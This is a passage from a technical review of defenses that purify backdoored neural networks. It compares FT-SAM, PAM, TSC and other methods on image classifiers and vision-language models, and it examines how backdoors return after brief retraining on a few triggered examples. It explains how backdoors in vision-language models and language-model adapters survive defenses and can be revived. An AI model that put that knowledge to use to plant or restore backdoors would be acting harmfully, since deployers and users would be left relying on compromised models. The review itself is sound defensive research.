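Against the input-aware attack, plain fine-tuning never reached the limit on any of the three datasets with the main networks (ResNet18 and PreAct-ResNet18). This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning leaves much of that backdoor in place.

Part of the worst-class loss is probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 noisy results will look bad even if purification harms no class in particular. Chance is less likely to explain the 52-point loss. The damage is also hard to predict, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was never the worst affected. A defender who cares about particular classes, such as stop signs, would have to check each one.

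### How the starting model affects the accuracy cost

Researchers usually measure how much a defense reduces accuracy by subtracting the model's accuracy after purification from its accuracy before. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that for some attacks this difference depends mostly on how the model was trained in the benchmark. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually over 100 epochs. For the WaNet, input-aware and BPP attacks, its settings schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training has already ended, so the learning rate never falls and the models finish with lower accuracy than they could have reached. Fine-tuning later recovers some of that accuracy, which makes the defense appear not to reduce accuracy.

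To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained a "twin" of each model with the same recipe but at most ten poisoned images, then applied the same defense to it. With the benchmark's own schedule, three methods based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by an average of 1.84 points. With the normal schedule, they lowered it by 0.78 points. Giving the BadNets twins the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. They replicated the reversal with FT-SAM.

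FT-SAM brings models to roughly the same accuracy regardless of where they started. Across four sets of CIFAR-10 twins whose starting accuracies spanned about three points, the accuracies after FT-SAM differed by less than one. Similarly, model accuracies in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues spanned almost ten points before FT-SAM and about three after it. A gain such as the six points for CLA therefore comes mainly from the starting model's low accuracy, and removing the backdoor need not have caused it.

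Comparisons between FT-SAM and plain fine-tuning on the same model remain valid because both methods start from the same point. Claims that a defense improves accuracy, or reduces it less for one attack than for another, are much less reliable.

### FT-SAM as a baseline in newer papers

The most detailed recent figures for FT-SAM come from Iwahana and colleagues, who compared it with seven other existing defenses and their own. They used clean data equal to 5% of the training set, a 10% poisoning rate and six attacks, none of them clean-label: BadNets, Trojan, Blended, WaNet, input-aware and LIRA, which learns a nearly invisible trigger.

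The comparison did not include plain fine-tuning. The nearest substitute is fine-pruning, which here removed a fifth of the neurons and then fine-tuned the rest for 50 epochs. The table also includes shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a 2023 method that trains the model on images altered to act like triggers. All values are percentages. The Tiny ImageNet averages cover five attacks, leaving out LIRA, and the other averages cover all six.

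| Dataset and network | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, FT-SAM | ASR, SAU | Accuracy before | Accuracy, fine-pruning | Accuracy, FT-SAM | Accuracy, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.57 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 93.73 | 93.48 | 92.86 | 89.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 13.63 | 6.46 | 2.59 | 92.20 | 91.39 | 90.25 | 88.15 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 65.36 | 34.09 | 0.09 | 94.23 | 94.83 | 94.57 | 92.85 |
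| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.95 | 0.28 | 2.66 | 62.15 | 58.37 | 53.97 | 54.22 |

When Iwahana and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FT-SAM had the highest average DER, ahead of their own method. This is good evidence for FT-SAM, since they had no reason to favor it. Its average ASR was close to the 2.47% Zhu and colleagues reported on the same dataset.

Zhu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.57% on GTSRB with PreAct-ResNet18, but Iwahana and colleagues found 34.09%. In their tests, the ASR after FT-SAM was still 100% for BadNets, 60.78% for Blended and 43.53% for Trojan. FT-SAM almost completely removed the other three backdoors.

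The BadNets trigger was a picture of a sunflower instead of a white square, but that would not explain the failure on Blended. The perturbation radius ρ may matter more. Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 8 on GTSRB and 2 on CIFAR-10, so a value that suits CIFAR-10 could be much too small for GTSRB. Accuracy on GTSRB rose slightly after FT-SAM, which also suggests that the method changed these models too little.

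On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM removed the backdoors but reduced accuracy by about eight points, twice the loss that Zhu and colleagues found with PreAct-ResNet18. Iwahana and colleagues' method lost about 3.5 points on the same five models. On ResNet-50, FT-SAM again did worst against BadNets, leaving an attack success rate of 26.27%.

FT-SAM ranked first by average DER on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, second on Tiny ImageNet, third with ResNet-50 and fourth on GTSRB. It remains a strong baseline but no longer leads in most of these settings. SAU has a more consistent ASR than FT-SAM across the four settings but usually lower accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues also chose one of their method's hyperparameters separately for each dataset, which may have improved its results.

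Clean-label attacks are another gap in this comparison. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) tested five earlier defenses, including FT-SAM, against six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Three of the attacks keep the labels correct. One of these, Narcissus, is newer and was not in the original FT-SAM experiments. Huo and Wolter report that each of the five defenses failed against at least one attack, while their own method handled all six.

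Their method has an advantage over FT-SAM, however, because it assumes that the defender controls training and has the poisoned dataset. It trains two new models on that data before cleaning one of them, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. Abad and colleagues also found Narcissus difficult to defend against on CIFAR-100, where the defenses that most strongly suppressed it reduced accuracy to below 10%.

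### Learning rate as a rival explanation

FT-SAM takes larger steps than plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate, which may explain some of its advantage. Raising the rate would give plain fine-tuning larger steps too.

Plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate does not reproduce FT-SAM exactly, as the earlier example with weights of 2 and 0.5 shows. At a rate of 0.01, FT-SAM lowered the large weight by 0.0107 and the small one by 0.0016. Plain fine-tuning would need a rate of 0.107 to lower the large weight as much, and it would then lower the small one by 0.0107 too. If both gradients shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, the required rate would rise to almost 10, because FT-SAM's perturbation does not shrink with the gradient, so no fixed rate can match both cases. Experiments are needed to show whether these differences help remove backdoors or whether any large enough step would do.

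Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely even when the learning rate is the same. On GTSRB with PreAct-ResNet18, Zhu and colleagues found an ASR of 45.77% for BadNets, while Song and colleagues found 1.92%. Both used clean data equal to 5% of the training set and an initial learning rate of 0.01, but Song and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs instead of 50 and used five times the weight decay. They also selected a saved version with a low ASR, although all three runs produced one.

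*TARE* also reports very different results for plain fine-tuning in two setups. With BackdoorBench's models, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 runs. In a separate setup with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, it did so in only one of eight runs, and the average ASR was 37%. A single published figure for plain fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well the method can work when its settings are tuned.

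The FT-SAM results also vary, for example on GTSRB. Pham and colleagues sometimes found, in their baseline runs on ordinary backdoors, that FT-SAM left more of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning did.

Abad and colleagues recommend giving every defense the same tuning effort. Here, that would mean trying a range of learning rates for plain fine-tuning and a range of radii and learning rates for FT-SAM. The settings would then be chosen using only clean data, for example by taking the strongest setting that lowers accuracy by no more than two points. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues report such a comparison.

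Results on the input-aware attack give the best reason to expect that FT-SAM would keep some advantage over plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning failed against this attack in Song and colleagues' tests despite the longer training, while FT-SAM reduced the ASR to about 1% in two independent sets of CIFAR-10 experiments. However, neither group reports trying a higher learning rate for plain fine-tuning on those models.

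### Transformers and vision-language models

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Iwahana and colleagues all use convolutional networks. The observation about convolution filters that motivated FT-SAM may not hold for transformers, which have a different structure.

In the CIFAR-100 tests reported in the review by Abad and colleagues, many defenses performed worst on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Trap and Replace, for instance, left an ASR of about 7% on the convolutional DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16. The review did not run FT-SAM, so it is unclear whether FT-SAM would also perform worst on the transformer.

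*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on plain fine-tuning for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them in words. The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by changing only the adapter, the small part that connects the image encoder to the language model. A trigger in the image made the model produce a fixed phrase.

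The table gives averages over the six attacks. Quality on clean images is the CIDEr score for captions and the VQA score for questions, so quality scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model and task | ASR before (%) | ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 96.0 | 82.6 | 120.8 | 132.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
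| LLaVA, questions | 97.5 | 95.6 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0 | 16.9 | 84.1 | 48.5 |

The low average ASR in the last row is misleading. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 7% or less for five of the attacks, but it damaged the model each time. For Blended, quality fell from 83.56 to 8.66. For the sixth attack, quality stayed at about 85, but most of the backdoor remained, with an ASR of 94%.

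Yang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the failures. They compared the weight changes that created each backdoored model with those from clean training. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but about one in each model was nearly perpendicular to all those from clean training. Removing these unusual directions reduced the attack success rate to zero. After plain fine-tuning, at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along them remained. Fine-tuning had evidently moved the weights in directions other than those responsible for the backdoor.

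The four defenses they compared with their own did not include FT-SAM. Larger steps would help FT-SAM here only if they also pointed in the right directions. Taking the same measurement on a model before and after FT-SAM would show whether they do. Karim and colleagues reported a favorable machine-translation result for FT-SAM, but it is a limited guide to how the method would perform on large general-purpose language models.

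## Whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed

A low attack success rate (ASR) means the trigger no longer changes most predictions, but it may still influence the model. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 5 points on every image without the trigger, and the trigger adds 6 points to the target's score. The model then predicts the target class on every triggered image. If purification cuts the addition to 4 points, the model predicts the correct class every time and the ASR falls from 100% to zero. Two-thirds of the trigger's effect on the score remains, however, so a small change to the weights could bring the backdoor back.

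*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) looked for such remnants by briefly retraining purified models on data that included a few triggered images. The retraining produced a high ASR in models purified with each standard defense tested, including FT-SAM, but not in a model that had never had a backdoor.

### Retraining on a few triggered images

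For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues assembled 1,000 images and put the trigger and the attacker's label on ten of them for SSBA, five for BadNets, two for CLA and one for Blended. They then trained each purified model on the set for five epochs.

They gave the same treatment to a clean model and to models that had gone through "exact purification", which fine-tunes on correctly labeled images that contain the true trigger. A real defender could not use this method, but it shows what thorough removal might look like.

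The table gives average ASRs in percent. The CIFAR-10 rows cover all four attacks, and the last two rows leave out CLA.

| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | FT-SAM, before retraining | FT-SAM, after | Clean model, after | Exact purification, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 3.0 | 87.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 2.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5% | 3.5 | 57.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
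| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 4.0 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5% | 2.2 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5% | 7.1 | 87.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In the first setting, the attack success rate after FT-SAM rose from 2.14% to 100% for BadNets, from 2.01% to 78.93% for Blended, from 4.80% to 72.20% for SSBA and from 3.14% to 97.91% for CLA.

Other defenses did no better overall. ASR recovered by about 82 points on average with ANP, a pruning method, and by about 85 with feature-shift tuning, which purifies a model by pushing its internal features away from their old values. Min and Qin had themselves introduced feature-shift tuning in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). ASR recovered less with FT-SAM than with the other standard defenses in three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, but more than with the two others tested on CIFAR-100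 and Tiny ImageNet.

Min and colleagues ran FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1 for 20 epochs, while the method's developers used a radius of 2 for 100 epochs. Training longer with the larger radius might move the weights further from the backdoor and slow its return, but nobody has reported testing this.

The outcome also depends on how much retraining the model gets. Min and colleagues used very few triggered images because just ten BadNets images would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found a similar limit with language-model adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. They cut the ASR to zero by deleting the direction in each adapter layer that responded most to the trigger. One epoch on five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. The clean base model was still at 0% after one epoch but also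 reached 100% after the second, so a test run only after the second epoch would have shown no difference between the two.

Fast relearning is evidence that part of the backdoor remains, but only if a clean model learns the same trigger much more slowly, as it did in Min and colleagues' results.

### Traces in the neurons

Researchers can also look for remnants of a backdoor without retraining anything. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. To compute it, researchers identify the neurons involved in the backdoor, compare their activations in the backdoored and defended models, and average the similarity over the layers. The paper argues that defended models respond to the trigger more like the backdoored model than like a clean one.

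In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a separate group (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied both this measure and the retraining test to CIFAR-10 models, but did not test FT-SAM. The table gives averages over the seven attacks that have both results, with the coefficient rescaled to run from 0 to 1. BTI-DBF reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them. BI-BAU, the group's own method, trains the model on images altered to act like triggered ones.

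| Defense | Backdoor existence coefficient | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 44 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71 |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80 |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 10 |

SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficient, but one regained most of its backdoor and the other very little. ANP left the clearest traces of the backdoor, yet its model relearned the backdoor more slowly than SAU's. Evidently, a low score for activation similarity does not guarantee a low score for relearning speed, or vice versa.

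### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why the backdoor returned so easily, Min and colleagues examined the models that lie between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁. Linear interpolation mixes the two in proportion:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

If a weight is 4 in the backdoored model and 1 in the purified one, it is 3.25 at t = 0.25. At each value of t, Min and colleagues measured the backdoor error, which is 100% minus the ASR.

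With exact purification, the backdoor error stayed high until t, the purified model's share of the mixture, dropped below 0.2. With the usual defenses, the backdoor came back sooner. At t just under 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) already exceeded 20% with these defenses, compared with at most 2% with exact purification. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual methods stop as soon as the ASR is low, when the model is still close to the backdoored one.

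They also describe a barrier in backdoor error between the purified and backdoored models, and infer that the two lie in separate basins of the loss surface. That inference is weaker, because a barrier normally means that two models both have low error while the models between them have high error. Here the backdoored model has a backdoor error near zero and the purified one has an error near 100%, so the error has to rise somewhere between them.

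Min and colleagues found almost no barrier between the two models on clean images, so a defender with only clean data could move from one model's weights to the other's and see hardly any change in accuracy.

Two purified models can be equally flat even though the backdoor is much easier to restore in one of them. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its clean loss is ½a², and the backdoor works whenever b is above 1. The backdoored model is at (a, b) = (0, 2) and the purified one is at (0, 0.9). Both have a clean loss of zero and a λmax of 1, so they are equally flat, but raising b by slightly more than 0.1 would restore the backdoor in the purified model. A model at (0, −3) would be just as flat, but b would have to rise by more than 4 to restore the backdoor.

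In this example the clean loss has no slope along b, so neither plain fine-tuning nor FT-SAM would change b. Real networks are less extreme, since FT-SAM lowers the ASR using only clean images. But its objective has no term for distance from the backdoored weights, and a flat minimum of the clean loss can lie very close to them.

### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues designed path-aware minimization (PAM) to push the model further away. Where SAM steps towards higher loss, PAM steps towards the backdoored weights:

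d = W₀ − W

W ← W − η·∇L(W + ρ·d/‖d‖)

The loss L covers clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels. In the two-weight example, with b = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, PAM computes its gradient at b = 1.4. The backdoor still works there, so the triggered images produce a high loss and the update lowers b. This continues until b is about 0.5, when the trigger no longer works even in the shifted model. In the purified model, b would then have to rise by about ρ before the backdoor worked again.

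PAM needs only one gradient computation per update, because it gets the direction of its step by subtracting one set of weights from another. It must keep a copy of the backdoored weights. The published algorithm starts at W = W₀, where the difference d is zero and has no direction, so an implementation needs a special rule for the first update.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retraining, compared with 87.3% for FT-SAM after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68% during purification. PAM's average ASR after retraining was 4.97% with ResNet-50, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

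The step size ρ strongly affects the ASR after retraining. For Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut this ASR from 33.29% to 2.69%, while clean accuracy before retraining fell from 94.03% to 93.34%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and CLA. A defender does not know the attack and could not choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

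#### The reconstructed triggers

PAM's advantage over FT-SAM could come from its data as well as its update step, because PAM trains on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, whereas FT-SAM uses only clean images. To test this, Min and colleagues ran SAM on the reconstructed triggers. The resulting models' average ASR was 15.2% before retraining and 96.5% after, so the triggers alone do not explain PAM's result.

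The control may have had poor settings, though, because combining SAM with reconstructed triggers did much worse than either part alone. The combination left an ASR of 42.49% for Blended, compared with 2.01% for FT-SAM and 0% for BTI-DBF. The opposite control, PAM's step with clean images only, is missing. It would show whether a method restricted to FT-SAM's data could gain the same protection.

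#### A less favorable repeat

PAM did much worse in the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues (the BI-BAU group), which covered ten attacks. Its ASR after retraining averaged 45.18%. For BadNets it was 58.10%, compared with 1.47% in Min and colleagues' own experiment on the same dataset at the same 10% poisoning rate. The highest ASR was 82.50%, for Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass. The BI-BAU group blame the reconstruction step, which they say cannot recover triggers that closely resemble normal features of the image, but that would not explain the BadNets result.

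Even training on the true trigger left an average of 10.04%, with 70.80% for Refool. The results table has no row for a clean model, so it is unclear whether the Refool backdoor survived or whether any model would learn Refool quickly from two examples.

BI-BAU itself averaged 12.48% after retraining, but clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 84.18%, about six points.

### Leaving the region through weight symmetry

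*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC), a method that moves a model away from its backdoor without reconstructing any trigger. TSC relies on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons output 3 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 7 and adds the results, the total is 3·2 + 5·7 = 41. Swapping the neurons along with their multipliers still gives 41, though the weights are now in different places.

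TSC uses this freedom in two stages:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible. Join the two models with a curve, train the curve on clean images, and pick a model partway along it.
2. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original again. Train a second curve between the two and pick a model partway along it.

Each curve has the form

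γ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ_A + 2t(1 − t)·θ_M + t²·θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the two endpoints and training changes only the middle point θ_M. Peng and colleagues choose t = 0.4, which gives the three sets of weights shares of 36%, 48% and 16%.

Although both endpoints of the first curve contain the backdoor, the models between them mix unrelated neurons, which disrupts everything the network has learned. Training on clean images repairs its ordinary behavior but does not train it to recover the backdoor. The second stage restores more of the lost accuracy. One round was not enough, so Peng and colleagues ran three, with light fine-tuning between rounds.

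Their theorem offers only limited support, and the experiments are stronger evidence. The theorem shows that a worse match between the endpoints raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve, but a higher bound does not imply a higher loss. The result also applies to both clean and triggered images.

The next table compares TSC with FT-SAM, with values in percent. The first six rows are for CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% poisoning. The averages also include lower poisoning rates and newer attacks. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

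| Test | ASR, FT-SAM | ASR, TSC | Accuracy, FT-SAM | Accuracy, TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.50 | 1.90 | 92.19 | 89.19 |
| Blended | 29.59 | 10.53 | 93.00 | 90.14 |
| LF | 7.44 | 3.78 | 92.89 | 88.50 |
| SSBA | 2.87 | 2.18 | 92.71 | 89.43 |
| CLA | 57.18 | 2.38 | 92.59 | 90.04 |
| BadNets placed in a flat region | 60.03 | 1.12 | 92.16 | 91.02 |
| Average of 16 CIFAR-10 tests | 32.9 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
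| Average of 16 ImageNet100 tests | 42.7 | 4.2 | 83.7 | 78.7 |

TSC removed more of the backdoor in every row but lost more accuracy, especially on ImageNet100. With a larger radius, FT-SAM might also have removed more of the backdoor and lost more accuracy. FT-SAM's published ASR for CLA is 5.70% with the same dataset, network and poisoning rate, a tenth of the figure here. TSC also takes 1,200 epochs of training (three rounds of two curves, at 200 epochs each), compared with 100 in FT-SAM's published CIFAR-10 settings.

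The attack by Pham and colleagues places the backdoor in a flat region of the loss landscape. FT-SAM left most of this backdoor in place, while TSC almost eliminated it, which suggests that moving through a different part of weight space can work when searching for flatness doesn't. Peng and colleagues also tested TSC against an attacker who knows about it and trains a curve of backdoored models in advance, and they report that TSC still worked.

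These figures all come from models tested immediately after purification. TSC's second stage also moves the model back towards its original weights, so its low ASR does not show whether the purified model would resist retraining better than one purified with FT-SAM.

### When relearning matters to a defender

If a defender never changes a purified model's weights again, relearning speed matters only as a sign that some of the backdoor remains. A low ASR on the original trigger is still a real improvement, but a modified trigger might work.

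Many people train downloaded models further, often on data from the web or from users. An attacker who poisoned the first dataset may be able to reach the second, and already knows the trigger. In Min and colleagues' Blended test, one triggered image in 1,000 was enough to restore an ASR of 79% after FT-SAM. The risk extends beyond image classifiers. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a vision-language model, pruned models regained a high ASR after retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples. Checking new training data therefore remains important after purification.

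Fine-tuning on clean data can also revive some backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues saw this in a pruned BadNets model, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack designed to stay hidden until the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. It is unknown whether a model purified with FT-SAM would regain its backdoor this way, because Min and colleagues always included triggered images in the retraining set.

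The defender would probably not notice if the backdoor returned. When it did in the ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning, clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.
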